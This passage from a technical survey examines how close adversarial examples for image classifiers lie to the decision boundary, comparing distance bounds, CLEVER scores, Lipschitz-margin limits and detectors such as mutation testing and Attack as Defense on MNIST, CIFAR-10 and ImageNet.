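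Training can also change which classes are nearby. Paiton and colleagues found a more even mix of rival classes in the 50 directions around each CIFAR-10 image after adversarial training, for eight of the ten original classes on ResNet-50 and six of the ten on a larger network.

The main rival class for an adversarial example is the class of the clean image it came from. The earlier bound, d(x′) ≤ ρ − d(x), usually concerns the boundary with this class. It does not limit the distance to a third class, because the attack may not have needed to move the image toward that class.

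#### CLEVER scores by class

*Attack as Defense* gives CLEVER scores towards particular classes, ranked by the probability that the network assigns them, so the predicted class ranks first. The table shows the average scores for CIFAR-10, with ratios calculated as before.

| Rival class | Clean score | Carlini–Wagner score | Carlini–Wagner ratio | JSMA ratio | BIM ratio | FGSM ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
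| Second-ranked | 0.4141 | 0.0005 | 828 | 32 | 11 | 1.4 |
| Fifth-ranked | 0.4657 | 0.0925 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Least likely | 0.4829 | 0.1035 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |

The Carlini–Wagner ratio falls from 770 for untargeted scores to about 5 for the fifth-ranked class. Clean images contribute little to this drop because their scores are similar for every rival class. Adversarial examples' scores rise about 200-fold from the second-ranked class to the least likely one. *Attack as Defense* explains that the second-ranked class of an adversarial example is often the class of the original image. The tiny score therefore reflects how close the example is to the boundary that the attack has just crossed.

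He and colleagues' search along random directions supports this explanation. Around Carlini–Wagner examples, most directions led to the same class, more so than around clean images. The success of the majority votes suggests that this class was usually the original one.

For the fifth-ranked and least likely classes, the ratios for Carlini–Wagner, JSMA and BIM are all between 4 and 8. How precisely an attack stops at the boundary greatly affects the distance to the original class but has little effect on the distance to the others.

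A gap of about 5 remains, and on MNIST the Carlini–Wagner ratio is about 27 for both classes. Part of the gap may come from the logit difference in the score's numerator. Suppose a clean image has logits of 10 for the correct class, 2 for the runner-up and 0 for a third class. If the attack stops when the top two tie at 6, the lead over the third class shrinks from 10 to 6. That change would explain less than a factor of two, so either the slopes the score measures must also be steeper around adversarial examples, or the third classes really are closer.

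#### Steps to a random class

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, found no such gap on ImageNet. They built a detector on two properties that they expected clean images to combine:

- Random noise should hardly change the network's output. The detector adds Gaussian noise and rejects the input if the predicted probabilities change too much.
- An attack should need few steps to change the label, either to a randomly chosen class or to any other class. The detector rejects the input if the attack takes too many.

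The second test rejects inputs that are too hard to attack, whereas *Attack as Defense* rejects those that are too easy. Yu and colleagues start from the view that a clean image in a high-dimensional space is close to the boundary with any given class, but that few directions lead there.

They tried both tests on 1,000 ImageNet validation images and on adversarial images made from them by an attack that ignored the detector. The noise test separated the two groups perfectly. The number of steps to a random class did not separate them at all, because both groups needed very few steps.

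An adversarial example has just crossed the boundary of its original class, but a target class chosen at random from a thousand has only about a one in a thousand chance of being that class. The test therefore almost always compares distances to classes other than the original, and an adversarial example's distance to those need not be unusual. Noise can move the image back into its original class without that class having to be specified.

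The attack also made the two groups similar. It was designed to produce the clean image's probabilities with those of the correct class and the target class swapped. If it succeeds, the leading class has the same lead over every third class as before. The Carlini–Wagner attack can reduce that lead because it stops when the top two classes are tied. This difference may be one reason why *Attack as Defense* found a gap for third classes and Yu and colleagues did not.

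Both properties are weaker on CIFAR-10, where Yu and colleagues' network tolerated noise of only σ = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for their ImageNet network. Yu and colleagues also expect clean images to be relatively farther from the boundary in the smaller input space, and they recommend the detector only where both properties hold.

The measurements by Paiton and colleagues are compatible with those by Yu and colleagues, although Paiton's group says its results contradict the idea, which it attributes to Yu's group, that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause adversarial examples. Even if 50 directions around an ImageNet image led to a nearby boundary, they would be 50 out of about 150,000, so random noise would almost never point along them.

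The running times of Yu and colleagues' detector suggest that whether clean or adversarial images are closer to the boundary depends on the class the attack aims for. On ImageNet, the attack towards a random class took an average of 0.40 seconds for clean images and 1.06 seconds for adversarial images made with PGD, which makes the clean images look closer. The attack towards any other class took 4.5 seconds for clean images and 0.14 seconds for adversarial ones, which makes the clean images look much farther away.

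But these times cannot reflect distance alone. The nearest boundary is never farther away than the boundary with a random class, yet for clean images the attack took eleven times as long to find the nearest one. Yu and colleagues describe a likely cause in their CIFAR-10 results. When a network is almost certain of its prediction, an attack that only tries to lower that certainty has almost no gradient to follow and needs many steps, even if the boundary is close.

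## Whether an adversarial example has to lie near the boundary

Most of the attacks compared so far stop at or soon after the first change of label, so their adversarial examples could lie close to the boundary merely because of when the attacks stop. An attacker who continued might end up deep inside the wrong class's region. Any limit on the length of the perturbation also limits how deep the attacker can go, whatever the method, but it does not always put the adversarial example closer to the boundary than the clean sample it came from.

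### A limit that holds for every attack

The argument that explained why efficient attacks end close to the boundary applies to every attack. If adding δ to a clean sample x changes its label, the straight line back from the adversarial example x′ ends with a stretch of length d(x) inside the original class's region. The line must meet the boundary before that stretch, which gives

d(x) + d(x′) ≤ ‖δ‖

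This argument holds however the attacker chose δ and whenever the attack stopped. It works in any norm, as long as the two distances and the perturbation use the same one, because lengths along a straight line add up in every norm. If the line passes through a third class's region, it meets a boundary even sooner.

An adversarial example is therefore closer to the boundary than its clean original whenever the perturbation is shorter than 2d(x), where d(x) is the length of the shortest successful perturbation. For the adversarial example to be three times as far from the boundary as the original, the perturbation must be at least 4d(x) long.

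In the linear example, the clean point is at distance 1 from the boundary. The fixed step of 1.5 straight towards the boundary ended 0.5 past it, exactly the limit of 1.5 − 1. The adversarial example is therefore closer to the boundary than the clean point, although this attack has no stopping rule. A step of 2.5 in the same direction ends at (−0.5, −1.5), where the score is −7.5. This point is 1.5 past the boundary, again exactly at the limit, so it is farther from the boundary than the clean point.

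A long perturbation can still end near the boundary. A step of 2.5 that changes only the first coordinate ends at (−1.5, 0.5), where the score is −2.5 and the distance to the boundary is only 0.5.

### The matching limit on the logit margin

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, proved a similar result for logit margins. Let m(x′) be the lead of the class that the network predicts for the adversarial example. In the ℓ2 norm,

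m(x′) ≤ √2 L‖δ‖ − m(x)

Here the Lipschitz constant L limits how far the whole list of logits can move per unit of change in the input.

The proof needs only two of the logits. Let y be the predicted class of the clean sample and j that of the adversarial example. Class y leads class j by at least m(x) at x, and class j leads class y by at least m(x′) at x′. Let a be the rise in logit j from x to x′, and b the fall in logit y. Then a + b is at least m(x) + m(x′). The logit vector moves by at least √(a² + b²), so √(a² + b²) is at most L‖δ‖. The sum a + b is at most √2 times √(a² + b²), and reaches that value when a and b are equal.

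If √2 L‖δ‖ is smaller than the clean margin, the right-hand side is negative and no perturbation of that length can produce an adversarial example. This condition is the usual Lipschitz certificate of robustness.

In the linear example, the limit can be exact or loose, depending on how the score f is divided between the logits. If class A has the logit f/2 and class B has −f/2, each logit changes by at most 2.5 per unit, so L is 2.5√2 and √2 L is 5. For the step of 1.5, the limit is then 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, which is exactly class B's lead there. If class A instead has the logit f and class B always has zero, the boundary and all the distances stay the same, but L is 5 and the limit rises to 5.6, more than twice the true lead.

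#### When the Lipschitz constant is unknown

For standard deep networks, the values of L that researchers can prove are too large for the limit to be useful. Suppose a clean image has a margin of 10, the perturbation has length 0.6, and √2 L would be 20 if L described only the area around the image. An adversarial example could then lead by at most 2. If the smallest provable value of √2 L is 2,000, the limit becomes 1,190, far above any lead the network is likely to produce.

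Zhang and colleagues apply the limit to networks whose architecture fixes L at 1, a constraint that usually lowers accuracy on clean images. With a budget of 0.3, no adversarial example for such a network can have a margin above 0.42. They also apply the limit using an L estimated from the input under examination. To estimate it, they attack the input, measure how much its margin falls, and divide that drop by √2 times the larger of the distance moved and the budget.

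The estimate can be too low, and then the inequality proves nothing. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues computed the smallest L that satisfies the inequality for each pair of clean and adversarial images and compared it with the estimate. On a standard CIFAR-10 network attacked with BIM, the estimate was too low for 37% of adversarial examples at a budget of 0.05, by about 5% on average, and for 17% at a budget of 0.3, by about 15% on average.

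At a budget of 0.1, the estimate was high enough for 76% of the BIM examples but for only 9% of those from an attack that searched for the largest possible lead within the budget. Taking the largest of several estimates raised the 9% to 98%, but a larger L also loosens the limit. An ℓ∞ budget loosens it further, because the factor √2 becomes 2 and L can be up to √n times as large for an input with n values.

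Zhang and colleagues also derived a limit on how close an adversarial example can get to the interior of the wrong class. Let x̃ be a point where that class's lead reaches a local peak. Since x and x̃ have different labels, the inequality applies to them too, and they must be at least (m(x) + m(x̃))/(√2 L) apart. The perturbation covers at most ‖δ‖ of that distance, so the adversarial example is at least the remainder away from x̃. A short perturbation therefore can't reach a point where the wrong class has a large lead unless the logits change steeply along the way.

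#### A large lead at a short distance

In real networks, the logits often change steeply. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares five steps of PGD with 1,000 steps of the boundary attack, which uses only the network's decisions. The networks were trained on ImageNet10, a small subset of ImageNet, and both attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class. The networks gave that class a probability of about 50% for the boundary attack's examples and nearly 100% for PGD's, yet the PGD perturbations were always smaller.

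For the same clean image, a smaller perturbation means a smaller maximum distance between the adversarial example and the boundary. This maximum was therefore smaller for the PGD examples that the networks classified with near certainty than for the boundary attack's examples, on which the networks were undecided. The PGD examples may still have lain farther past the boundary, because the boundary attack is designed to end right beside it. But a high probability for the wrong class is not evidence that an adversarial example lies deep in that class's region.

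### Budgets that leave room

The distance bound also implies that every successful adversarial example within a budget ε is closer to the boundary than any clean image whose predicted class no perturbation within ε can change. The adversarial examples lie less than ε from the boundary, and those clean images lie at least ε away.

How much this explains depends on how many images withstand the attack. The table shows how often the attack, which Zhang and colleagues designed to maximise the lead, changed the label at several ℓ2 budgets.

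| Budget | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.4% | – |
| 0.1 | 26.1% | 14.1% |
| 0.3 | 80.7% | 33.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 46.6% |
| 1.0 | – | 70.3% |

At a budget of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, adversarial examples must be closer to the boundary than as many as 89% of clean images. The true share may be lower, since the attack could have missed some perturbations. At a budget of 0.5, the budget guarantees this for at most 1.5% of clean images, so any difference between the two groups has to come from how the attack works or from the shape of the boundary.

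Many experiments use a far larger budget, such as the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.74. After standard training, nearly all the test images that Paiton and colleagues examined lay within 0.25 of the boundary. For an image at distance 0.25, the adversarial example is guaranteed to be closer to the boundary only if the perturbation is shorter than 0.5. With a perturbation of 1.74, the example could lie up to 1.49 past the boundary, about six times as far from it as the clean image.

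Adversarial training restores part of the guarantee by moving the boundary away from clean images. In He and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation grew from 0.18 with standard training to 0.83 with adversarial training. Twice 0.83 is 1.66, only slightly less than the longest perturbation the budget allows.

#### Measurements of fixed-budget examples

The bound describes what a large budget permits, but an attack may use much less than the full budget. The FGSM examples that He et al. generated on CIFAR-10 used the whole budget of 8/255. Measured along random directions, these examples were farther from the decision boundary than those from the group's own attack, which made smaller perturbations, but closer than clean images were.

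The results for ImageNet were different. In a preliminary test with 450 validation images, FGSM examples withstood random perturbations much better than the other adversarial examples, and the mix of classes around them was more like that around clean images. But random directions usually miss the nearest part of the boundary, so a more direct test would run a strong minimum-norm attack on both the fixed-budget examples and their clean originals and compare the lengths of the perturbations it finds.

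Yu and colleagues came closer to such a test by counting the gradient steps an attack needed to move an image into a randomly chosen class. Ordinary adversarial examples needed about as few steps as clean images. The group then gave the attacker a second goal of keeping the network's output stable under Gaussian noise.

After about 100 steps of optimisation, the new examples were as stable under noise as clean images and needed more steps than clean images to reach a random class. After 400 steps, the middle 40% of the two groups hardly overlapped. Yu and colleagues conclude that the attack had pushed the images far into the target class's region.

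This is the best evidence that an adversarial example can be harder to move across a boundary than a clean image, though it concerns steps towards a random class, not the distance to the nearest boundary. The attackers could also change every colour value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which often left visible distortion. On ImageNet, this allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 39, which is too large for the bound to matter in practice.

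### Asking for a larger lead

An attacker can push Carlini–Wagner examples farther past the boundary by raising the confidence κ, the lead in score that the wrong class must reach. In the linear example, the score changes by 5 per unit of distance, so setting κ = 5 lengthens the shortest perturbation from 1 to 2. The adversarial example is then as far from the boundary as the clean point.

*Attack as Defense* tests this setting as a way for attackers to evade its detector. It runs the attack on 100 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with κ between 0 and 8, and uses CLEVER scores to estimate the distance to the boundary. The "limit" columns below apply the distance bound, assuming that the attack with κ = 0 found the shortest perturbation.

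| κ | MNIST length | Limit | CLEVER | CIFAR-10 length | Limit | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 | 0 | about 0 | 0.41 | 0 | about 0 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 2.32 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 2.53 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

Attackers can therefore move adversarial examples farther from the boundary by using a longer perturbation. On CIFAR-10, raising κ from 0 to 8 lifted the average score from about 0 to 0.13 and made the perturbation 2.4 times as long. At κ = 6, its average length was exactly twice the length at κ = 0. The average adversarial example could be farther from the boundary than the average clean image only when κ was above 6. On MNIST, the limit on the adversarial examples' distance stayed below half the clean distance even at κ = 8.

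The CLEVER scores rose much less than the limits. The scores may be too low, as they often are, or the extra length may have moved the images sideways along a curved boundary. The number of iterations in the same experiment, apparently those a second attack needed to change the label again, grew more steadily. It rose from about 1 to 34 on CIFAR-10 and to 43 on MNIST, almost in proportion to κ.

The clean scores from the paper's first experiment, 3.56 for MNIST and 0.39 for CIFAR-10, are a poor basis for comparison here. The κ test followed a different study's setup, so the networks may have been different. On MNIST, the clean score is also more than twice the length of the perturbations that succeeded at κ = 0, which would be impossible if the score were a true lower bound for the same network and norm.

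An attacker may also be unable to achieve a large lead within a given budget. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ2 limit of 1.6, the attack succeeded for 72% of images at κ = 0, 21% at κ = 10, and none at κ = 15 or above. On a standard MNIST network with a limit of 8.4, it always succeeded, even at κ = 20. Whether an attacker has to stay near the boundary therefore depends on both the network and the budget.

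### Withstanding noise without going far

A larger lead indirectly helps an adversarial example stay misclassified when noise is added. OptMargin, an attack by He and colleagues, optimises for this directly. It was designed to defeat a defence by Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Zhenqiang Gong that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and usually corrects ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples.

OptMargin surrounds the image under attack with 19 further points. Each lies in a random direction, perpendicular to the other 18 directions, and all are equally far from the image. On CIFAR-10 the distance is 1.74. The attack then minimises

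‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₂₀)

Each ℓ is a Carlini–Wagner penalty for one of the 20 points, including the image itself, and it falls to zero as soon as the network misclassifies that point. The resulting adversarial example has 19 points around it that are also misclassified. He and colleagues chose this arrangement because a random perturbation is then likely to land between those points.

The attack defeated the majority vote, which was right for only 5% of OptMargin examples on CIFAR-10 and 1% on MNIST. The next table gives the average length of the perturbations on networks with standard training, converted to the ℓ2 norm. The limits again assume that the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 found the shortest perturbation, so the first row also estimates the clean images' distance to the boundary.

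| Attack | MNIST length | Limit | CIFAR-10 length | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 2.05 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| OptMargin | 4.42 | 2.37 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 40 | 5.99 | 3.94 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| FGSM | 6.13 | 4.08 | 1.74 | 1.56 |

(The FGSM figures cover only successful attacks, 91% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, so its limits are less exact.)

An adversarial example can be robust to noise and still lie closer to the boundary than the clean image. On CIFAR-10, OptMargin's perturbations were 37% longer than the shortest ones, so its examples lay at most about 0.07 from the boundary on average, compared with 0.18 for the clean images. Most of these examples still kept their wrong label under noise several times as long as the perturbation.

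So little extra length is enough because random offsets in a high-dimensional space move the example only slightly towards the boundary. If the boundary is flat, only the part of each offset that points towards it matters. For an offset of length 1.74 in 3,072 dimensions, that part is typically 1.74/√3,072, or about 0.031. The example has to lie farther past the boundary than the largest of 19 such parts, which averages about 1.8 times the typical size, or about 0.058. OptMargin's actual extra length was close to this estimate, at 0.067 after standard training and 0.054 after adversarial training.

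On MNIST, the same calculation predicts an extra length of 0.55, but OptMargin needed 2.37. A flat boundary is a poor approximation here because OptMargin's offsets had a length of 8.4, about four times the distance from a clean digit to the boundary. The average perturbation was slightly more than twice as long as the shortest one, so OptMargin examples could lie as far from the boundary as clean digits. In the smaller ImageNet test, OptMargin's perturbations were 1.9 times as long as the Carlini–Wagner ones, just short of the factor of two needed to lie that far away.

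Cao and Gong had tried the simpler approach of multiplying a finished Carlini–Wagner perturbation by a constant. For a linear classifier, doubling the shortest perturbation moves the clean sample to a point equally far from the boundary on the other side. Doubling is less reliable for deep networks. He et al. report that the doubled perturbations fooled the vote for 63% of MNIST images, and that an ℓ∞ version multiplied by 2.8 fooled it for 85% of CIFAR-10 images. Both attacks had to reach a chosen class, which is harder than reaching any wrong class, as OptMargin does.

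He and colleagues searched for the boundary along random directions, and their results are consistent with the flat-boundary estimate. In most of these directions, the boundary was farther from OptMargin examples than the noise in the vote could reach, but still closer than it was to clean images. On CIFAR-10, the search moved in steps of about 0.43 in ℓ2 distance, too coarse to detect a boundary only 0.07 away. On MNIST, where the bound leaves OptMargin more room, the distances for OptMargin examples and clean digits overlapped so much that no single cut-off on the smallest or the median distance could separate the two groups.

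## How well boundary distance separates attacked inputs from clean ones

Most of the comparisons so far have used averages, and two groups with very different averages can still overlap. This overlap matters for a detector, which has to classify each input separately. If a detector based on distance to the boundary can catch adversarial examples only by also rejecting many clean images, then many clean images must lie about as close to the boundary as the adversarial ones.

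### Changing the network instead of the image

A network's decision boundary moves when its weights change. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) reasoned that even a small shift should change the label of an image near the boundary more often than that of an image far from it. They therefore tested each unaltered image on hundreds of slightly altered copies of the network, called mutants.

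In their main experiment, they made each mutant by multiplying the weights of a few randomly chosen neurons by −1. At the lowest mutation rate on MNIST, this changed 3 of the network's 236 neurons. They kept 500 mutants whose test accuracy was at least 90% of the original network's. An image's label change rate is the share of these mutants that label it differently from the original network. The average label change rates at each dataset's lowest mutation rate were as follows:

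| Input | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, correctly classified | 1.28% | 2.20% |
| Clean, misclassified | 14.58% | 17.95% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 12.07% | 19.77% |
| DeepFool | 37.62% | 30.84% |
| JSMA | 50.80% | 28.65% |
| FGSM | 47.56% | 14.06% |
| FGSM, made on a substitute network | 44.94% | 10.36% |

Adversarial examples from every attack changed label at least nine times as often as correctly classified clean images on MNIST, and nearly five times as often on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial examples lying close to the decision boundary.

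The differences between attacks on MNIST do not fit that explanation well. The Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to end at the boundary. If mutations are equally likely to move the boundary either way, an image on the boundary should change label on about half the mutants, but the attack's examples did so on only 12%. FGSM examples can land well past the boundary, yet they changed label about four times as often.

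A likely reason is that mutation testing measures distance only indirectly. A mutant relabels an image when its changed weights shift the scores for that image by more than the logit margin. Whether this happens depends on both the distance to the boundary and how strongly the weights affect those scores.

In the linear example used earlier, the points (1, 0.5) and (−7, 6.5) both have a score of 5 and lie at distance 1 from the boundary. Suppose a mutation adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation 1, to each weight. The change in the first point's score then has a standard deviation of about 1.1, and the point's label flips about four times in a million. The second point is much farther from the origin, so the change in its score has a standard deviation of about 9.6, and its label flips 30% of the time.

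Something similar may happen to a heavily altered digit if it pushes the network's units to unusual values. A high label change rate therefore shows that a prediction is fragile, but it is only indirect evidence that the image is close to the boundary.

### Clean images that the network gets wrong

Misclassified clean images behaved much like attacked ones. On MNIST, their label change rate was slightly higher than that of Carlini–Wagner examples. This rate separated misclassified digits from correctly classified ones with an AUC of 0.969, and Carlini–Wagner examples with an AUC of 0.958. On CIFAR-10, the AUCs were 0.919 and 0.926, respectively. Wang and colleagues count these unaltered but misclassified test images as adversarial.

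Mickisch and colleagues measured the distance itself with DeepFool and found that misclassified images lie significantly closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, after both standard and adversarial training. The network was usually confident about both groups, so its confidence would not have distinguished them. They suggest using distance to detect natural errors.

Their proposed explanation is that cross-entropy loss penalises mistakes, so training pushes the boundary towards misclassified images. Most images that the network got wrong in one epoch had also been wrong in the epoch before, which fits a boundary that approaches the same images over time. When the boundary passes one of them, the network classifies that image correctly, but the image is still very close to the boundary.

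This explanation works for training images but less well for test images, which do not contribute to the loss. Misclassified test images were also close to the boundary. Another possible reason for this closeness is that misclassified images often resemble two classes, and any fairly accurate classifier would place such images near the boundary between them.

Closeness to the boundary is a sign of a likely error, and attacks are only one source of errors, which matters when attacks are rare. Wang and colleagues turned the label change rate into a detector that keeps trying mutants until it has enough evidence to decide. On CIFAR-10, it used 86 mutants on average and caught 90.6% of adversarial and misclassified images, but it also flagged 26% of the correctly classified ones.

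Suppose this detector checks 1,000 unaltered test images. The network misclassifies 9.5% of test images, so it would get about 95 of these wrong and 905 right. The detector would flag about 235 of the correctly classified images and, if it catches natural errors at its average rate, about 86 of the misclassified ones. In total, it would flag more than 300 images although none had been attacked, and the network would have misclassified just over a quarter of them.

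### Counting the steps to a new label

The detector in *Attack as Defense* comes closer to measuring distance. It attacks each input and counts the steps until the label changes. Any attack that takes small steps can work, and the paper tests BIM in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, JSMA and a version of the boundary attack. FGSM is unsuitable because it always takes one step.

With BIM, the number of steps needed to cross the boundary is roughly the ℓ∞ distance to it divided by the step size. In the linear example, a step that lowers both coordinates by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.7. The clean point (1, 0.5) has a score of 5 and needs eight steps to cross the boundary. Its DeepFool copy, only 0.02 past the boundary, needs one step to return. The copy made with a fixed step of 1.5 has a score of −2.5 and needs four. Another clean point, (0.6, 0.05), has a score of 2 and needs only three, so any threshold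 that flags the fixed-step copy would also flag this clean point.

The same problem occurs on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the AUC of the detector based on ℓ∞ BIM for two networks, with test accuracies of 80.3% and 90.5%.

| Attack to be detected | Weaker network | Stronger network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.712 | 0.899 |
| BIM | 0.864 | – |
| JSMA | 0.955 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | – | 0.990 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.998 | 0.918 |

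On the weaker network, almost every Carlini–Wagner example needed fewer steps than almost every clean image, but an FGSM example needed fewer than a clean image only about 71% of the time. As with the CLEVER scores, the difference comes from where the two attacks leave their examples.

*Attack as Defense* attributes the low FGSM figure to the weaker network, whose clean images are also easy to attack. The higher figure on the stronger network supports this. But the AUC for Carlini–Wagner examples fell from 0.998 on the weaker network to 0.918 on the stronger one, where every attack should have become easier to detect. The attack's constant c also rose from 0.02 to 0.6, which may have left the examples farther past the boundary.

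The detector did better on the other datasets. On MNIST, its AUC was at least 0.987 for every attack on both networks tested, and on ImageNet it was between 0.973 and 0.981.

Even where the averages are far apart, the detector flags many clean images as adversarial. On the stronger CIFAR-10 network, BIM needed an average of 65 queries for clean images and 14 for adversarial ones. To compare the detector with mutation testing, Zhao's group set the threshold at 35, so that it flagged about as many clean images as mutation testing did (up to 26%). It caught 93.0% of adversarial examples, slightly more than mutation testing. About a quarter of the clean images must therefore have changed label in little more than half the average number of queries for clean images. On ImageNet, the averages were four queries for clean images and one for adversarial ones, and a threshold of two caught 95.2% of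 adversarial examples while flagging 10.4% of clean images.

A detector with a high AUC can also perform poorly at a strict threshold. In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested inputs by adding small amounts of Gaussian noise and measuring how much the network's output varied. On records of network traffic, this test had an AUC of 0.934 for BIM examples but caught only 28% of them at a 5% false positive rate.

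On MNIST, the noise test's AUC ranged from 0.924 for FGSM to 0.969 for Carlini–Wagner. The same system includes a test that ignores the boundary and checks whether the network's label matches the class whose examples the input most resembles. Its AUC was at least 0.969 for all four attacks, so it worked better overall on these digits than the test based on closeness to the boundary.

### A false-positive rate that traces clean distances

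Zhang and colleagues based their two detectors on the limit that a Lipschitz constant places on an adversarial example's logit margin. The simpler one directly tests an input's distance from the boundary.

Let z be the input under examination and m the logit margin of the class that the network predicts for z. The detector runs a ten-step attack that may move at most ε from z and that stops if the label changes. If the attack ends at z′, the estimated Lipschitz constant is

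L′ = (m(z) − m(z′)) / (√2 · max(‖z − z′‖, ε))

The detector flags z as adversarial if

m(z) + m(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε

Since z′ is never more than ε from z, the maximum in the first formula is always ε. The right-hand side of the second formula is therefore just m(z) − m(z′), and the condition becomes

m(z) + m(z′) ≤ m(z) − m(z′)

Subtracting m(z) from both sides leaves m(z′) ≤ −m(z′), which is true exactly when m(z′) is zero or negative, meaning the attack has reached or crossed the boundary. The condition no longer contains the Lipschitz constant, and the detector flags an input exactly when a short attack within ε can change its label.

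In the linear example, the clean point has a margin of 5. If the attack moves the point 0.8 straight towards the boundary, the margin falls to 1. The left-hand side is then 6 and the right-hand side 4, so the detector accepts the point. If the attack moves it 1.2, the margin falls to −1, the left-hand side is 4 and the right-hand side 6, and the detector flags it.

The false-positive rate at a given ε is therefore the share of clean images that this attack can push to the boundary within ε. The rates at several values of ε show how clean images' distances to the boundary are distributed, so those distances don't need to be measured separately. The next table gives these rates for four networks. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. All distances are in the ℓ2 norm.

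| ε | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | VGG16 with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.3% | 4.0% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 74.8% | 18.0% | 24.6% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 29.8% | 34.4% | 14.0% |
| 1.0 | 99.6% | – | 54.8% | 25.0% |

On the standard VGG16, the attack's success rate at a budget of 0.2 was 55.4%, so about half the clean images lie within roughly 0.18 of the boundary. This agrees with the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation of 0.18 that He and colleagues measured on another CIFAR-10 network. Distances for individual clean images vary at least tenfold, since about 15% of the images lie within 0.05 of the boundary and 7% withstood the attack even at 0.5.

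Adversarial training shifted the whole distribution of inputs farther from the decision boundary. On the adversarially trained network, the detector flagged 29.8% of clean images at a budget of 0.5, almost the same share as at 0.1 on the standard network. On ImageNet, it flagged 25% of clean images at a budget of 1.0 with ViT-B/16 and about the same share at 0.3 with ResNet-50.

These rates can understate how many clean images are close to the boundary, because ten steps may not be enough to find it. On ImageNet, the attack that searches for the largest possible lead changed 46.6% of labels at a budget of 0.5, compared with the detector's 34.4% on ResNet-50. Some of ViT-B/16's apparent advantage could likewise come from its boundary being harder to find rather than farther away.

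At small budgets on CIFAR-10, however, the detector flagged clean images more often than the stronger attack changed labels. At 0.05, the rates were 15.3% and 11.4%. Misclassified test images may explain this. They count as clean in the false-positive rate and tend to lie near the boundary, but an attacker has no reason to target them.

Zhang and colleagues' second detector also uses the distance from the input to a nearby peak of the margin. Its false-positive rates were within two percentage points of the simpler detector's on all four networks, except for a 2.4-point difference on the adversarially trained one. An appendix gives noticeably lower rates for the simpler detector on CIFAR-10, from 7.5% to 70%. These rates may come from an earlier version of the formula, since the paper mentions a revised denominator.

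#### Adversarial examples and their own originals

An exact version of the simpler detector would flag every input within ε of the boundary. It would catch every adversarial example made within the budget, because the distance bound puts them all less than ε from the boundary. In practice, the ten-step attack caught all BIM examples on the standard VGG16 and 97.0% to 98.0% of them on ViT-B/16.

But the exact detector would also flag the clean original of every adversarial example it caught. If a perturbation no longer than ε can change an image's label, that image lies within ε of the boundary. The detector would accept only clean images whose label no attack within the budget can change.

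The measurements fit this account. At all four budgets on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the detector flagged a larger share of clean images than BIM turned into adversarial examples. At a budget of 0.1, the detector flagged 29.5% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and BIM converted 20.3%, while on ImageNet the shares were 9.0% and 4.7%.

Guaranteeing detection produces even more false positives. Zhang and colleagues also tested SortNet, a CIFAR-10 network whose architecture fixes the Lipschitz constant at 1. On this network, they could provably catch all attacks within the budget by flagging every input whose top score led the runner-up by a small enough margin that it could be an adversarial example. This rule flagged 10.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.1 and 58.5% at 0.5, while the detector based on a short attack flagged 9.3% and 35.3% at those budgets. Some of the extra flagged images are probably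 robust, but the Lipschitz bound is too loose to identify them.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of these detection rates are for attacks that did not try to evade the detector. *Attack as Defense* notes that the mutation-testing research did not consider informed attackers, and *MANDA* assumes that the attacker knows nothing about its detector.

When Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who knew the detector, no attack on CIFAR-10 both fooled the network and escaped detection. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% succeeded against the simpler detector and 0.9% against the second. The distance bound implies low success rates for any attacker who stays within the budget. At large budgets, these low rates are less meaningful because the detector may also reject most clean images. At a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the simpler detector stopped every attack but rejected 92.7% of clean images.

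In *Attack as Defense*, at most about 3% of the informed attacker's examples escaped the detector on a standard MNIST network. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the attacker's success rate was at most 3% with the detector and up to 72% without it. *Attack as Defense* tested only one kind of informed attack and dismissed another as infeasible. Yu and colleagues' experiment with informed attackers and a larger budget, described earlier, gave a less favourable result.

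Florian Tramèr (2022) gave a more general reason for caution in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showing that a detector reliable against perturbations up to ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2.

Suppose the detector accepts a clean image x, which the network labels correctly, and rejects every point within ε of x that the network mislabels. Given an input z, the new classifier searches all points within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts and returns the network's label for that point.

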